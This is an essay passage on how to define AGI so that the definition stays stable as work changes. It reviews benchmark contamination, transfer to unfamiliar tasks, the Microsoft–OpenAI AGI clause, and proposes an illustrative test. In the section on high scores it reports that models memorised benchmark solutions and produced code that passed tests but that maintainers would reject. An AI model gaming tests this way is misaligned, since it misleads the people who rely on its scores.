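One simple test compares a model's results on questions published before its training cutoff with its results on later ones. Older models sometimes did much worse on the later questions. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o passed 52.0% of the Java programming tasks published before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its pass rate was 35.8% before the cutoff and 21.6% after it. The rate did not fall in OCaml or Haskell, less common languages in which the model had done poorly all along. Memorized published solutions had probably raised the earlier Java and Scala scores.

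Newer models mostly show no sharp drop of this kind. In *InteractBench* (2026), six models' scores changed only gradually as the researchers limited the test to increasingly recent programming problems. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no visible decline on 2026 exams. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), which covers ten subjects in Vietnam's national exams, has the best design. It compares the 2025 exams with those released in June 2026, using human candidates' marks to adjust for changes in difficulty, and the models did not do significantly worse on the newer exams. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a set of 40 tasks in which AI tries to rediscover published scientific findings, also showed no consistent advantage for findings from before the cutoff, though the results varied widely.

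These studies are good evidence that recent models don't depend on remembering answers. But a medical exam from 2026 covers much the same medicine as one from 2025, while a new job may require knowledge that nobody had written down when training ended. *LibEvoBench* (2026) comes closer to that situation by testing models on the commands programmers use to call software libraries, which change from one version to the next. Models did worse on commands that had changed, and longer reasoning did not supply the missing facts. They did much better when given a short description of the command, which a person new to the job would also need.

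### Unfamiliar languages and games

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six AI coding agents on four languages that hardly anyone uses. One of the languages, Brainfuck, has so few commands that even simple programs become long strings of symbols. The problems were easy, such as sorting a list of numbers.

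The six agents had scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which AI fixes faults in real software, but they scored between 11.3% and 99.7% on the unfamiliar languages. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 were at opposite ends of that wider range, though they had been only 1.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who tested them only on familiar repairs would have thought them about equally good. Testing a broader range of familiar work would have helped somewhat, since they were 24 points apart on another coding benchmark, but it would still have missed most of the difference.

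The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language, instead of writing it themselves, and tested the results. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79. The agents had carried an old skill into a new setting, as people often do when they change jobs. Written advice about the method barely helped the weaker agents, but a library of working tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 12 problems to 64.

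These languages are obscure rather than new, so the agents may have seen them in training. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, uses games that its designers invented. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

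According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra also completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished them. About 500 members of the public took part in the human tests. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions needed, but they did not.

Part of the rise came from the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard software, which keeps only the notes the model writes, its best score was 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore objects to comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. The higher score seems more relevant to whether AI could take on new work, because an employer would use whichever software worked best.

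ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a new employee often has to learn the goal from people who disagree about it. Developers may also have trained on similar games, as Chollet and colleagues suspect happened with the earlier puzzles.

The results again show that a score on an old test can be a poor guide to performance on a new one. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the original ARC puzzles, close to GPT-6.2's 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 5.8% against GPT-6.2's 100%. The table doesn't specify which software each model used, so some of the gap may come from the software rather than the models. Still, the best systems now do well on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while other systems that do nearly as well on familiar tasks do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

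### Learning on the job

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 text games with hidden rules, some deliberately contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players could try each game five or ten times and use what they had learned in earlier rounds. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game.

The best student in each game peaked at an average of 84.3 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the best of two dozen students is a demanding standard, and the peaks of the top five students averaged 75.1. Over all rounds, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the best students averaged 53.5. The students varied their approach more. After a bad round, the top three students reached a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI agents.

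Li and colleagues also changed the characters and layouts between rounds while keeping the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then improved by 2.2 points a round instead of 4.9, because it tended to restart its experiments with each new character. Claude Opus 5's improvement per round fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. An AI that learns a rule in one office but doesn't recognise it in the next would be slow to take up new work. The stronger models seem to be overcoming this weakness.

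The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) looks more like employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each, covering 89 roles. In one sequence, an engineer first lists the faults in an old chip design, then needs that list to repair the design, and finally writes a warning for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences.

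Those figures make the AI look worse than it was. A system that failed an assignment automatically failed the rest of the sequence, and it had to satisfy every item on a checklist to pass. If a system had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, it would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the sequences, close to the actual results. The exam also has no human scores for comparison. The more worrying result for AI is that feedback and a second attempt added only 5.3 points for the median system, but the feedback named only a broad category of error, so a person might not have gained much from it either.

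*AhaBench* (2026) concludes that today's leading agents are "not yet continual learners". The agents lost much of their improvement once the researchers withdrew hints, and they depended on procedures they had been given. Both *AhaBench* and the exam tested models that could keep notes but whose networks did not change. Developers might get better results by letting a model's network change as it works.

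### High scores and finished work

Mazeika and colleagues start their argument from an AI that has mastered today's jobs, but benchmarks can exaggerate how close AI is to that point. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which leading models reproduced details of a task's solution word for word when given only the task's identifier. The audit also found faulty tests in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, so some of the scores reflected the quality of the tests.

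Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026) asked software maintainers to review AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected about half. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what AI can do.

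More recent systems have similar trouble with whole projects. In *DeliverBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the intermediate steps of 11 professional projects, but 65.0 on the final work. In a financial investigation of a company, it scored 88.4 on the steps and 54.6 on the final work. Success rates also depend on the standard for acceptable work. Across all runs in *EverydayBench* (2026), 53.9% passed when the pass mark was 75%, 31.7% when it was 85%, and 7.4% when it was 95%.

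These gaps suggest which skills a list of short tasks leaves out, though they concern existing work and so don't show directly that skills fail to carry over. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compares financial models built by 24 AI agents with professional practice. The agents' pass rates were about 25 points higher on mechanical aspects than on those requiring judgement. New work probably needs more judgement than old work, because nobody has had time to write the procedures. An AI could therefore score well on a list of today's tasks and still be weak at what a new job requires most.

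### Work that AI has created

AI has created new work, including directing agents, testing models and checking their output. A list of human work from 2020 would include little or no directing of agents, so how well AI does this new work is an early indication of whether it can take up jobs that arise because of it.

People still direct agents on large projects, but each person can direct more work. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that about 500 accounts contributed to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated those times, so AI also did some of the new work of measuring AI.

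AI is doing more of the work of testing models. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), AI created about 600 coding tasks and graded other models' solutions. Three engineers reviewed a sample of 30 tasks and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. They considered 40 of the AI grader's 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the AI had failed a solution because the task description left out information the solver needed. AI also graded the Continual Learning Exam, using 16,125 criteria that people had written.

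People still do much of the final checking. Kadam used AI to help screen 6,942 records for a review of research on AI-written code, then reviewed all of its decisions. Mazeika and colleagues used human graders because judging a freelance project can require learning a new program and inspecting many files, which they thought automated graders could not yet do. None of these studies reports what share of the new work AI does, but they suggest that it already does many of the individual steps, while people set the standards and decide whether to trust the result.

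### Whether checking will remain human

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human checking to become the scarcest resource in the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on people's time and experience. If an AI writes 100 contracts in an hour and a lawyer needs half an hour to check each one, the contracts still take 50 hours of legal work. The firm must either limit how many it uses or sign some that nobody has checked.

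Catalini and colleagues think many firms will choose the second option, since they gain from the extra output while others bear part of the risk. They also expect qualified checkers to become harder to find, because junior employees learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. Experts who record their knowledge also supply the data used to train AI to replace them.

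Catalini and colleagues argue that AI can take over any task that can be reduced to a measurement, however prestigious, and that people will keep the work that nobody can measure. METR's result fits this account well, because the AI code passed the tests but still fell short of what the maintainers wanted. The gap between mechanical and judgement work in the financial models also fits it well.

But they also say that AI is steadily turning unmeasured things into measured ones, and that machines may eventually handle unfamiliar situations as well as people do. If so, the shortage of human checkers might be temporary. OpenAI reports that flaws in its coding tests have become easier to detect as models improve, which suggests that checking work can become easier as doing it does.

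Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes serious mistakes in 10 of every 100 reports, and a second AI catches nine tenths of them, so that one faulty report gets through on average. If half of the mistakes come from shared blind spots, the checker misses all five of those and a tenth of the rest, so an average of 5.5 get through. This is a serious objection to having a model check its own work, but a weaker one if the checker is a different model or can run the code and inspect the accounts. Human checkers also set a modest standard for AI to meet, since the experts who graded GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

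Catalini and colleagues include accepting liability for the result as part of verification. A law could reserve that role for people however well machines checked the work, so it is human-reserved work, and we can learn little from it about what AI can do.

Checking was also already part of human work in 2025, done by auditors, editors and building inspectors, so a complete list of that year's work would include it. An AI that could do *all* of that work could check things as well as people do. So if Catalini and colleagues are right, AI will fail to master part of today's list, rather than master the whole list and then fail at new work. Their forecast is a problem for a threshold of "most" work, because an AI that was bad at checking could still pass by the 2025 weights, however important checking became later.

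### A direct test

Researchers could test whether mastery carries over by giving an AI work from occupations that first appeared after its training data ended. They would match each new occupation with an older one that had similar pay and took people about as long to learn. Recently hired workers and the AI would do tasks from both occupations using the same manuals and tools, and experienced people would grade the results without knowing who produced them.

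The human scores are essential because new work may be harder for everyone. Suppose the results were as follows, with invented figures:

| Share of tasks done acceptably | Older occupations | New occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Recently hired people | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

People lost 5 points when they moved to new occupations, and the AI lost 20. The extra 15 points would need another explanation, most likely that the AI's mastery depended on familiarity with the older jobs. If the AI had also lost about 5 points, a base-year list would look like a sound proxy. An AI that did badly in both the old and new occupations would not settle the question, because it would not have mastered the old work.

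Researchers would have to match old and new tasks carefully, because the two can differ in ways that have nothing to do with whether an AI saw them in training, such as length or style. In *Excess Separability* (2026), a simple classifier with no access to the AI under test could tell older test items from newer ones with about 86% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 51%, little better than guessing, when the items were divided at random. Researchers would also need to record how new each occupation's tasks were, because a new job title may describe familiar work.

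With pass rates around 70%, such a study would need about 330 tasks in each column to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The real number would be higher, because tasks from the same occupation tend to resemble one another and the human scores add uncertainty.

Timing is probably the biggest obstacle. Kadam could test current models on programming contests held after their training data ended, because new contests take place all the time. Occupations appear much more slowly, and a developer may replace a model within months. Researchers could keep an older model and test it on several years of new occupations, but the result might not apply to its successors. They could also repeat the study every year with the latest models and combine the results. Even then, they would learn only about occupations a few years away from the training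 data, and not about a change as big as aeroplane design would have been for a machine that had learned its trades in 1900.

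## Writing a definition that can be applied in later decades

Learning whether mastery of today's work carries over to new jobs would take years, so anyone defining AGI now has to do so without knowing. Microsoft and OpenAI were in that position in 2019, when they signed a contract that tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. They changed the arrangement several times and seem to have abandoned it in April 2026, before anyone had to apply it.

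### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and received a licence to some of its "pre-AGI" technology. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearly identical to the Charter's. When OpenAI announced the deal, it described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field as well as the world's experts and master more fields than any one person. A system might master ten sciences this well and still be unable to do most paid work.

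OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, according to a description of the company's structure quoted in Fortune (2024). Since Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare it early. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft accepted it because it was so far behind on AI.

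In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a test for "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder reports that AI would pass if OpenAI's board found it capable of earning the maximum profits that investors were entitled to, which then came to $92 billion for Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a total of about $100 billion for the earliest investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* suggests that OpenAI had to actually earn the profits, but the more detailed accounts say that the ability to earn them was enough, and that Microsoft had to approve the method for judging that ability.

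A profit test doesn't need a list of occupations, so it can't go out of date in the same way. But to decide whether a system *could* earn $100 billion, the board would have had to predict prices, competition and demand, and Microsoft could have disputed every prediction. OpenAI's executives also reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That would have been hard to defend under the original wording, because programming is a small part of economically valuable work.

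In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Less depended on the result by then, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived first (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

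In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the clause, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, gives the same interpretation. The announcement does not mention AGI or explain the change.

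The companies revised who would decide and how much money was at stake, but as far as the public record shows, they never specified which year's work counted. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2029, the panel would have had to choose between the work of 2019 and the work of 2029, and decide whether directing AI agents, which hardly anyone did in 2019, counted as economically valuable work.

### Questions that name a year

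People who write forecasting questions face the same problem, because somebody eventually has to decide the answer. Many of them write "current" and leave the date out. *AI Timelines* gives three forecasters' median estimates of how long it would take before AI could automate 99% of "currently fully remote jobs", which were 4, 13 and 40 years. After 40 years, a reader would have to look up when the question was written to know which jobs it meant. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) asks about 2030, and a reader has to infer from its opening date, 30 October 2024, who the "current workers" are. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about AI that could automate 65% of "current labour" and marks it as perhaps impossible to resolve.

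The Manifold market *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* used 2024 as the baseline for one of its two tests. The answer would be yes if labour force participation fell to half that year's level, from 62.5% to about 31.3%, or if a broad measure of unemployment reached 50%. The market closed with the result "N/A".

The date made the starting figure clear, but the question still measured employment. If AI learned to do every job of 2024 and everyone moved to new work, participation would stay at 62.5%. It could also fall because more people retired. It is better to attach the date to the work itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind as common in forecasting. The threshold requires AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone uses it that way, but it doesn't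 cover roles that appear after 2025.

### Scoring definitions on stability

Aguilera Briones also proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI, which scores each one as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth across very different kinds of activity
- whether it states what role autonomy plays
- whether it specifies the standard or the people that a system must match
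- whether the same rule would have a comparable meaning over time

A definition scores high on the last criterion only if its threshold is set before the tests, its revisions are dated and apply only to later results, and the old results can still be interpreted. The Charter's definition gets "partial" on all five criteria. Aguilera Briones observes that the definition has no rule for reinterpreting its list of occupations as work changes.

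None of the five definitions that the paper scores in full gets a high mark for stability. Chollet's ARC puzzles get "partial" because the second version was much harder than the first and scores on the two are not directly comparable. ARC Prize published its revisions openly, so a definition can lose continuity even when its revisions are well documented.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring. According to the paper, nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores, so the difference between a "partial" and a "high" is one person's judgement. The observation that the Charter's definition has no rule for revision doesn't depend on the scores, since anyone can check it by reading the definition.

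The paper also examines who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the verdict and who may change the definition. It notes that Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate a threshold that no longer suited them, but a government that had adopted the same threshold could not take part in the negotiation. A definition for public use therefore needs rules for revision that are set in advance.

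### An illustrative definition

The definition that follows is an illustration assembled from the positions on changing work. Nobody uses it, and its numbers are choices that another drafter could reasonably make differently. A system counts as AGI if it meets these conditions:

1. It can do at least 80% of the base-year basket, which is the work people did for pay in 2025, weighted by what they earned for it that year.
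2. It can do at least 80% of a fresh sample of new work, which people began to do for pay after 2025. Each kind of new work keeps the weight it had in the year it joined the list.
3. The pass mark is the same for old and new work, and a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other.
4. The tests leave out whatever part of a task law or customers reserve for a human being. They also leave out any step that people already left to machines when the task joined the list.
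5. Professionals who don't know who did the work find it acceptable. It costs no more than people charged when the task joined the list, adjusted for inflation.
6. The system gets the training, tools and feedback that a qualified new hire would get, and nobody reprograms it for a particular job.
7. A named organisation that no AI developer funds or controls runs the tests and publishes the results.
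8. That organisation dates every revision and applies it only to later tests. It also runs some of the same systems on the versions before and after the revision.

The base-year basket keeps the threshold fixed, and the new-work sample identifies systems that can do only the jobs of 2025. Both are expensive. GDPval's 1,320 tasks took experts about seven hours each, so doing them all once would take more than 9,000 hours. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that the benchmark involved hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars. GDPval still covers only a fraction of paid work. The new-work sample would be a recurring expense because testers would have to draw different tasks for each round.

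O\*NET's list of emerging tasks and the Census Bureau's job titles would help testers identify new kinds of work, though both lag behind changes in the economy. Testers would have to keep the tasks secret until the test. Sarma and colleagues recommend hidden test sets and a steady supply of new questions, since AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years.

Fixing the weight of each new task when it joins the list prevents Baumol's effect from shrinking the credit for new work that AI has made cheap. However, an occupation that starts small and grows large keeps its small weight. A drafter could update the weights every ten years, but prices would then affect the score again.

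With a separate pass mark for new work, nobody has to decide how much new work matters relative to old. A mark of 80% is well above "most" but leaves room for mistakes by the judges. If they wrongly rejected one acceptable piece of work in ten, a perfect system would score 90% and fail a mark of 95%. The exact figure is still somewhat arbitrary. The idea of general intelligence gives no reason to choose 80% over 75% or 85%, which makes the definition less clear.

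The exclusions need the most judgement. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* excludes jobs that legally require a human, which a lawyer could check. But some customers want a human even when no law requires one, so the illustrative definition excludes those cases too. Like the surveys of AI researchers, it excludes only the part of the task that needs a human.

The exclusion for machines can't cover everything people do with a machine's help, because that would remove much of the newest work. Someone who directs AI agents in 2030 decides what the agents should build and whether the result is good enough. Those decisions belong on the list, but the code the agents write does not. Testers would have to separate human work from machine work in thousands of tasks, and in some jobs people and machines will work together too closely for testers to do this cleanly.

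Existing benchmarks already use blind grading by professionals, and it costs less than the tasks do. The cost limit uses earlier prices because wages might adjust to the cost of AI, as they do in Restrepo's model. But few readers will have a sense of what an hour of bookkeeping cost decades earlier.

The condition on training keeps developers from building a separate program for each job, but it also makes some tests last weeks instead of hours. Testers would probably use these longer trials for a small part of each sample and shorter tasks for the rest.

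A definition of AGI should specify who decides whether a system meets it, as the AGI clause shows. At first, one party to the contract could declare AGI by itself, and the later panel's members and criteria were not public. Sarma and colleagues want long-term funding for evaluation outside the leading AI companies, and list METR, Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations already doing parts of this work. Any organisation that judges whether systems are AGI would need funding for decades, and perhaps a way for developers to appeal. People would also have to get used to saying that a system was AGI according to a particular judge.

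The rule on revisions prevents a change in the list from looking like a change in AI. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* simply uses the newest official version if a successor with comparable scope appears. That settles which version counts, but a harder version could lower the best score even if AI hasn't changed. If a system is instead tested on both versions in the same month and scores 70% on the old one and 61% on the new one, readers know that the new version is about nine points harder for that system. They can allow for this when comparing later scores with earlier ones. Running both versions roughly doubles the cost of testing in any year with a revision.

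### Five test cases

Most of the scores in these cases are invented or rough, and the first case moves the base year from 2025 to 1800.

| Case | Old work | New work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines, with 1800 as the base year | At most about 75% | Close to 0% | Not AGI |
| A pocket calculator | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | Not AGI |
| A system that is strong only on old work | 92% | 35% | Not AGI |
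| AI that can do everything, though people prefer human performers | About 100% | About 100% | AGI |
| A strong system when almost no new work has appeared | 92% | Too few tasks | No verdict |

Roughly three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800. Even if modern farm machines could do all of that work without drivers, they would fall just short of 80% of the old work, measured by employment. That margin is uncomfortably small, and the machines would have met a threshold of "most". The new-work sample rules them out much more clearly, because tractors cannot type letters, design aeroplanes or counsel patients, and could not be trained to.

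The calculator fails because the tests exclude arithmetic, which people already left to machines in 2025. Its billions of extra calculations don't count either, since nobody paid a person to do them. If the base year were one in which people still calculated by hand for a living, the calculator would get credit for part of one occupation.

The two separate marks are meant for cases like the system that scores 92% on old work and 35% on new work. If testers combined the scores and gave old work 80% of the weight, the total would be 80.6% and the system would pass. If new work later grew to half of the total, the same system would score 63.5% and fail. Under the illustrative definition, it fails in both years, and readers can see why from the published scores. The testers should also give the new tasks to recently hired people. If those people scored only 40% after the same training, the sample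 would be too hard, and the AI's 35% would be weak evidence of how well it can learn.

In the fourth case, AI can play the violin as well as any soloist, but audiences still buy tickets to see a person play. Listeners who don't know who is playing cannot fault the AI's recordings. The AI passes, although violinists keep their jobs and employment figures may hardly change. This is the right result for a definition based on feasibility, but excluding work that people are paid to do because they are human could hide how much work remains human. If such work earned 60% of all pay, a system that barely passed would do 80% of the other 40%, or 32% of all paid work by value. The judge should publish the size of the exclusion next to the verdict.

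One year of little new work is a minor problem, because the sample can draw on everything that has appeared since 2025. The shortage becomes serious if the system's developers had already used all the new tasks in training. With 20 fresh tasks, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, compared with about four points for 400 tasks. The judge should publish the score on old work and withhold a verdict until there are enough new tasks. Testers who couldn't wait might use an invented company, as in the new-hire test, but would have to label the result as a test on artificial work.

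### Where the definition still fails

The definition avoids both forms of vacuity, since a system could pass it and most machines clearly would not. It would still give the wrong answer in some situations, the worst being a shortage of new human work caused by AI itself. If AI took over every new activity before anyone hired a person to do it, no new work would join the list, because the list contains only work that people have done for pay. The judge would then keep withholding a verdict from a system that was doing all the new work in the economy. To prevent this, testers could add activities that customers pay AI to do and that people could learn, then train some people for comparison, but this would make the new-work sample less clearly a list of human work.

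It is also not always obvious which work is new, since many new job titles describe partly familiar work. If the judges counted every small variation as new, a system could pass the new-work test with old skills, but they might find almost nothing to test if they accepted only unprecedented work. Aguilera Briones would presumably want a written rule for this, but any rule would leave borderline cases, and an organisation could get the verdict it wanted by choosing which of those to count as new.

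The base-year basket depends on the place it describes as well as the year. A list built from American statistics gives a lot of weight to American lawyers and very little to subsistence farmers, whose work is mostly unpaid and so not on the list. A worldwide list weighted by pay would still favour rich countries. Weighting by hours would give physical work a far larger share, which could change whether a system without a body counts as AGI.

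A pass also covers only the new work that exists at the time. A system that passed in 2035 could fail in 2045 if very different work appeared in between, so every verdict would need a date, such as "AGI as of 2035". A dated verdict might be enough for a contract, because the parties only need to know whether the condition was met on a particular day. A student choosing a career in 2035 would want to know about the next forty years, and would have to treat the verdict as evidence about that period, not a guarantee.
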